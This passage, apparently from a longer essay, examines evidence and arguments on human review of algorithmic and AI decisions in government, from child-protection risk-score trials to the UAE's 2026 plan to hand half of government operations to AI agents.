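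The tool's developer helped lead the research programme that included the trial, although Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance. The sample also included only 170 Black children, so the finding that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Newer field trials

A second child protection trial also found benefits, but through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a risk score provided more services and foster-care placements to children at the highest predicted risk, and changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

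The score helped staff in Colorado consider other information, while staff in Northampton acted on it more directly. Both trials found improvement, so there may be more than one good way to use a prediction, but the outcome in Northampton is less convincing. Grimon and Mills warn that new reports are a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who happens to see the child. A child in foster care also lives with different adults, so fewer reports about her don't necessarily mean the county was right to remove her.

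Outside child protection, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Some analysts received lists of cases drawn up by their managers, while others received lists from an algorithm that replaced the managers' judgement. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. In a separate part of the experiment, a tool that helped analysts plan by suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points.

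These trials are encouraging about decision support, but the law mostly concerns cases where an official receives a finished decision and has to approve or reject it. A benefits official in that position may behave quite differently from the staff in Colorado and Northampton, who received a number and had to work out what to do. The Allegheny evidence comes closest to the official's situation, since high scores there led to an investigation by default.

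### The case against relying on human review

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also concluded that the policies still let agencies adopt flawed systems while claiming to have dealt with the risks.

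The second flaw, the more original part of the argument, is that promising human review makes a flawed model easier to defend. An agency that proposed to refuse benefits with a biased model would meet strong resistance. The resistance weakens if the agency adds that "an official makes the final decision", even if nobody has checked whether officials notice the bias. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who signed, even if she had only four minutes and no way to check the score. Britain's welfare department similarly defended its fraud model by saying that officials had the final say.

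Green wants agencies to justify the use of an algorithm before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review and approve the justification. Some systems would therefore never be adopted, and officials would not have to correct them.

The strongest evidence against his first claim appeared around or after the time of his paper. Staff in Allegheny recognised some wrong scores, and the Colorado teams combined a score with their own knowledge well enough to protect children, so reviewers are evidently not always helpless. But this evidence doesn't refute his second claim, and it partly supports his proposal, because the Colorado county tested its arrangement, as he asks agencies to do. Most agencies that promise human review have not tested it.

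Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but argues for adding checks on them rather than giving up on review. Democracies already assume that officials are fallible, and respond with fixed terms, collective decisions and duties to give reasons. Laux proposes designing oversight of AI on the same principles.

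Green's proposal also faces the practical objection that public approval of every tool would take time, and the delay could allow injuries that a tool would have prevented. An agency could largely meet this objection by starting with a small trial, as long as it published the results and was prepared to stop. Flaws in human review do not justify going without it. Australia's aged care tool had no override, which made its errors harder to correct.

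Green and his critics could agree that an agency should not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has evidence that she corrects errors. They would still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it starts using the system, and about who should approve it.

### When review is likely to help

Reviewers need information that the system does not have. An official who sees only the system's data and its summary of that data can do little more than repeat the calculation. The Colorado teams heard the new allegation, which the model did not use, and the judges who improved on the bail algorithm used facts that it did not have. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some data out of a model may even help, because staff then know what they are there to contribute, though a model with less data may predict less well.

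She also needs time to use the information. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on advice. The Colorado result seems to contradict this, since complex cases benefited most there, but the likely reason is how the teams worked. About a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, which for five people is at least 75 minutes of staff time per report. The housing official with four minutes per claim would probably accept the recommendation in a complex case.

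A reviewer's authority to change the result means little if rejecting a recommendation takes far more effort than accepting it. An office can remove this imbalance by requiring a short reason for a random sample of acceptances and rejections.

*Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that people examine decisions more carefully when they feel accountable for them, and suggests that direct contact with the people affected might have the same effect. An official who has to phone a mother before cutting her rent support is likely to ask about the holiday pay.

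Reviewers often do not find out whether their decisions were right. When a Colorado team decided against an investigation, the family usually heard nothing and the team rarely learned what happened to the child. A benefits official hears about her mistakes mainly from people who appeal, so she learns little about people who do not appeal. Agencies could collect later outcomes for a sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system, and discuss them with staff a few times a year.

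Finally, an agency has to measure whether its reviewers improve the results, and the number of overrides alone is a poor guide. If two officials each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, they could still have corrected very different numbers of errors.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 10 | 45 |
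| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Both have an override rate of 5%, but A removes more than half the errors and B nearly doubles them. The agency could tell them apart by mixing in old cases whose correct result it has already established and attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them. It should keep these test cases from affecting real payments, and tell staff that the tests exist without identifying them.

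The agency should also compare override rates between groups. If reviewers set aside 30% of fraud flags for native-born claimants and 10% for foreign-born claimants with the same scores, selective adherence is one possible cause. Another is that the foreign-born claimants' files contained more evidence of fraud. To find out which it was, someone would have to reread files from both groups with the names and birthplaces hidden.

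## Arguments for keeping decisions in human hands

Many people believe that a person ought to decide even when human review doesn't improve a system's decisions, and experiments that measure improvement can't settle whether they are right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the main reasons for giving everyone a right to have a person decide their case, and concluded that none of them justifies a general right. Those who disagree with him usually rely on one of four arguments, about value choices, individual justice, accountability or competence. Each supports involving a person at a different point, so the argument a government accepts affects where it should involve people.

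### Value choices

The argument from value choices applies mainly to policy priorities:

1. A government that ranks programmes with different kinds of benefit has to weight those benefits against each other.
2. Facts about what the programmes achieve do not determine the weights.
3. The weights affect who gains and who loses, and the losers cannot opt out.
4. Anyone who makes such a choice for other people should have to answer to them.
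5. Software cannot answer to anyone, so people who can should set the weights.

The choice between clinics, roads and school meals illustrated the first two premises, since each programme ranked first for some weight given to health. The fourth premise is a democratic principle, and someone who thinks experts should govern would reject it. The conclusion is fairly narrow, because it still allows a computer to do the ranking once people have set the weights.

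A critic could object that a system might infer the weights from citizens' preferences. Voters choose between whole manifestos every few years, whereas a system could learn how much each person values a shorter hospital wait compared with a faster road. The idea has some public support. Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, cites a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people in 11 countries, in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm that had access to their data.

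Somebody would still have to choose among several defensible ways of combining citizens' preferences, and that choice can decide which programme comes first. Suppose 60% of citizens give health a weight of 0.3 and the other 40% give it 0.9. The median weight is 0.3, which puts roads first. The mean is 0.54, which puts school meals first. If the system counted the 40% twice because they are ill and have more at stake, the mean would be about 0.64, which would put clinics first.

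Preferences inferred from data also reflect people's circumstances and prejudices. A family may never visit a clinic because the nearest one is two hours away. If most citizens dislike a minority, a system that follows their preferences may recommend cutting the services the minority uses. Parliament could still treat inferred weights as evidence, or even adopt them, provided it could explain and reverse that choice. People would then have set the weights, as the argument requires.

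### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state owes each person a decision based on the particulars of her case.
2. A fixed rule or trained model gives the same result to any two people with the same recorded features.
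3. Nobody can list in advance every particular that might matter.
4. Only human judgement can take account of the ones that nobody listed.

Binns's earlier *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that some aspects of human behaviour could not be judged rightly in general terms. Suppose a benefit claim must arrive within 28 days, and the software accepts only illness and bereavement as excuses for lateness. A father is late because he spent the month looking for his missing daughter. The programmer could add this excuse to the list, but the next late claimant might have another that is not on it. With more data about each claimant, a model could compare him with a smaller group of similar people, but the result would still be based on what happened in other people's cases.

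The main objection to keeping decisions in human hands is that human judgement is inconsistent and biased. One official may be lenient in a case that a colleague would refuse. Huq adds that bias is harder to correct when it is spread over many officials' decisions than when it is in one model. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, a mistake that one conscientious official discovered. Huq thinks it matters more whether the system was flawed than whether everyone has such an official, because adding people could increase the total number of errors. He would rather audit the whole system than review single cases.

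This is a strong argument about accuracy, and it fits the evidence that even careful reviewers can add errors, but it does not address the first premise. An audit that cut wrongful refusals from 3% to 1% would help future applicants but not Taylor, who needed someone to look at her file. An agency can afford to do both if it limits individual reviews to the cases most likely to need them.

Consistency also requires judgement. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* gives the example of two college applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. The rule of treating like cases alike doesn't settle whether these two are alike. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach argues that in an already unjust society, algorithms fail to capture which cases are relevantly similar, and that identifying them takes a capacity for deliberation that only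 people have.

Governments can also limit discretion without abolishing it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes arrangements in which a decision-maker usually follows a rule but uses discretion in types of case identified in advance, or overrides the rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can itself create injustices. For example, if officials review only cases that draw complaints, people who write good letters will get individual attention while everyone else gets the model's answer. An agency could reduce this problem by sending unusual cases to an official whether or not anyone complains.

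The fourth premise is now the weakest. A language model can read the father's letter and respond sensibly to an excuse that no programmer thought of. Its response may be unreliable, but reliability could improve. The premise would then hold only if being judged by another person matters for its own sake, perhaps because that person can understand what it is like to fear for a child. Some claimants would feel strongly about this, though others would prefer a machine that accepted their excuse to an official who didn't.

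### Accountability

The accountability argument has three steps:

1. When a government uses its power over someone, somebody must be able to explain the decision, take the blame if it was wrong and, in serious cases, lose their position.
2. Software may help to explain a decision, but it loses nothing when people blame it or switch it off.
3. Therefore a person must be responsible for every decision.

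The responsible person risks becoming a scapegoat. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

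Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the indicator the operators needed.

The housing official with four minutes for each claim is in a similar position. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns of a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to a machine's shortcomings by adding a person to the process. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The official's signature satisfies the third step only formally.

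The best reply is to accept this objection and correct the third step. Somebody must answer for every decision, but that need not be the official who handled the case. The minister who approved the system, the manager who allowed four minutes per claim and whoever chose last month's pay as the measure of income could all have prevented mistakes that the official could not. Huq similarly argues that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied when they chose the training data and the features. Parliament or a court can ask those people to justify their choices.

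The corrected argument supports human review less than many of its supporters assume, because a minister could answer for a fully automated benefit. It gives more support to requiring the government to record, before a system starts work, who answers for its data, thresholds and the time allowed for each review. If nobody will answer for these, the government should not use the system.

### Competence

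The competence argument is that good decisions depend on context, and people often know or can find out some of the context that the data leave out. The Colorado social workers used such context when they combined a risk score with a new allegation. Pérez-Ortiz applies the argument to policymaking, which also involves negotiating, building consensus and responding to unforeseen situations.

This advantage may shrink as systems improve. Pérez-Ortiz, writing for a programme that ran from 2023 to 2025, observed that machines still struggled with structured reasoning tests. The models of 2026 struggle much less. Leaving decisions to people after they have lost their advantage can do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the human decisions that replaced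 it succeeded far less often.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that some context is missing because nobody recorded it. Even a very intelligent model can't know that a tenant's brother moved out yesterday unless someone tells it. But the tenant could tell a chatbot, so this argument holds only where people tell officials things they would not tell a machine. Huq suggests that people may sometimes be more open with a machine. Welfare claimants face a lot of stigma, and people who use the therapy chatbot Woebot have found it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. But a woman with a violent partner might confide only in an official she has met before. An agency could test this by randomly assigning claimants to be interviewed by an official or a chatbot and checking which interviews brought out more of the relevant facts.

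### A system that predicts perfectly

The four arguments depend to different degrees on the limits of present AI.

| Argument | Does it depend on present AI? | Where it requires a person |
|---|---|---|
| Value choices | No | Setting and revising the weights |
| Individual justice | Partly, because better systems may handle unforeseen circumstances | Cases that the rules or data did not anticipate |
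| Accountability | Only for explanations, because software has nothing to lose however well it works | Answering for the system, and for single decisions that the person had real power to change |
| Competence | Yes | Tasks that people still do better |

If a system could predict every policy's effects perfectly, ministers would no longer argue about whether a rent cap discourages building, and planners would know how much an identity register helps later reforms. A lot of political argument is about facts like these, so a minister's job would shrink considerably.

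Even a minister who had all the facts would have to make value judgements. Suppose an AI system predicts that a flood barrier will save 300 lives over 30 years, mostly those of people over 70 in a rich coastal town. Spending the same money on clinics would save 220 lives, mostly those of young children in poor villages. The minister has to decide whether age or poverty should count, how to compare a life saved now with one saved in 30 years, and whether destroying a wild estuary to build the barrier is a loss if no person suffers from it. She might also reject an option despite its good results, for example because the builders would have to force a community off its land.

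If a "perfect" prediction gives accurate probabilities rather than a certain outcome, the minister also has to decide how much risk to take. One plan might be sure to save 100 lives, while another has an even chance of saving 220 or none. The second saves 110 on average, but a minister could reasonably choose the first.

The system could also predict which policy the public would approve of, but policies change what people want. Suppose a motorway would lead people to move to the suburbs and buy cars, while a railway would lead them to settle near the stations, and in either case 80% would be glad of the choice ten years later. Even perfect predictions would then show equal approval for two quite different ways of living.

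Huq agrees that prediction has this limit, although he is sceptical of a right to a human decision. He points out that people must fully specify a machine learning tool's goals before it can work, and he considers such tools unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. He also thinks it may help to leave a law's aims partly open, because officials can then adapt it as circumstances change.

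Perfect predictions about individuals would test the argument from individual justice. Suppose a system could predict with certainty that a claimant would commit fraud next year. The agency could save money by refusing her claim now, but she has not yet done anything wrong. Most people would object to punishing her, so the state must owe her more than an accurate prediction.

### Automatic approvals and human refusals

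One common compromise is to let software approve claims but have a person make any refusal. Britain's welfare department does roughly this with advances of Universal Credit. The strongest argument for the rule is individual justice, because someone who gets everything she asked for has little reason to complain that nobody considered her circumstances.

The rule also gives officials more time for difficult cases. Reviewing 10,000 claims for four minutes each takes about 667 hours. If software approves 8,000 of those claims, officials can use the same hours to spend 20 minutes on each of the other 2,000.

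A human check is especially important when refusing a claim means accusing the claimant of lying. Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to distinguish two kinds of evidence. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, can guess that the screen is blue and will probably be right. A friend who sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour. A fraud score based on the records of similar people is like the owner's guess, because it would be the same whether or not this claimant had lied.

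Huq accepts that penalties based on such evidence do not deter fraud, since honesty would not have protected the claimant. He doubts that this gives her a right to a human decision, partly because a machine could also examine evidence about what she did. He is right that the kind of evidence matters more than who examines it. An official who refuses a claim only because the score is high gives the claimant no more protection than the software would.

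The rule is harder to apply when a decision is neither a clear yes nor a clear no. A housing office that awards a tenant 240 euros when she should get 400 has still approved her claim, and an aged care applicant whose funding is set one level too low has also been approved. To protect them, the rule would have to treat any award smaller than the person requested or previously received as a refusal. The rule also fails when places are limited. If a shelter has 50 beds, software that approves the first 50 applicants in effect refuses the fifty-first.

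Approvals can harm people too. An overpayment may become a debt, and a licence for an unsafe care home endangers the residents. Accountability is as important in these cases as in refusals, so lawmakers should consider who might suffer from a wrong decision, whether it is an approval or a refusal. An official may also know something that counts against a claim, so the competence argument applies to approvals as well. Reviewing a random sample of automatic approvals would reveal some of these mistakes.

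The rule treats a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment, which is a value choice. That choice is easy to defend for a family's food money but harder for a large business grant, so Parliament should decide which services the rule covers.

### The Emirati plan

The government of the United Arab Emirates favours automation more strongly than most. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents are meant for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. It promises to train its employees, introduce the agents in phases and continuously assess their performance and impact.

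The case for such a plan is serious. If renewing a residence permit takes three weeks because a clerk has to compare five records that all agree, the delay inconveniences the applicant without protecting anyone. AI agents could work at night and offer people services they didn't know they qualified for. As Huq argues, a government can also correct a flaw in a central system for everyone, while changing the habits of thousands of clerks takes years.

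Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan "reckless". They warned that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a chain of automated steps is hard to trace, and that citizens may have to prove their innocence. Besides the Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt, they cited Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing home care and some severely disabled people lost 20 to 50% of their support.

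The concern about scale is well founded. Emirati government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in the past year, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean more than 308,000 errors. But clerks make mistakes too, and nobody can say whether AI agents would be worse without knowing the clerks' error rate. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are also imperfect comparisons, because bad rules caused much of the damage. They are better evidence of what happens when governments ignore warnings than of what AI agents will do.

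The critics are more convincing about incentives. The government said it would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they implement the new standards and how well they master AI tools. A director whose career depends on speed has a reason to automate difficult refusals as well as easy approvals. The promised assessments of performance and impact could offset this, but only if they count as much as speed in the director's own evaluation.

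Progress so far has mostly been preparation. In May the cabinet approved the first categories of services to be moved and a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, Dubai Media Office reported. The first phase, which involved building skills, assessing services and choosing priority areas, was complete by September, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*. On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. Two days later, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported on the platform's first partners. An assistant called Mira, which will let people request services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

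Official descriptions of the plan have become more cautious. In August a senior official, Huda Al Hashimi, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the November strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures. That wording could include a service in which an agent only prepares the file. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services. He thought concerns about trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

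The target is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions people will keep. The strategy also aims to halve the time operations take and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government work by 90%. If 10% of decisions are wrong now, cutting errors by 90% would leave 1% wrong. But an accuracy rate of 90% can't rise by 90%, so the government needs to explain what it will measure. None of the targets WAM lists counts wrongful refusals or successful appeals.

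The UAE is also using AI for policy choice, where the OECD found much less activity than in administration. In September the government presented the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, estimate their impact and give ministers recommendations. Ministers still choose, so this is decision augmentation. The National reports that the system will take national priorities into account when it evaluates proposals, so someone has to decide how much each priority counts. Emirati ministers are appointed, not elected, so voters have less control to lose than they would in a parliamentary democracy. Publishing the weight given to each priority would at least let residents see which ones count most and object to that ordering.

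For individual services, the government could gain much of the speed it wants while leaving refusals to people. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because a system cannot read his employer's filings. An AI agent could renew permits when the records agree and pass his case to an official with the authority to approve it and the time to phone the employer.
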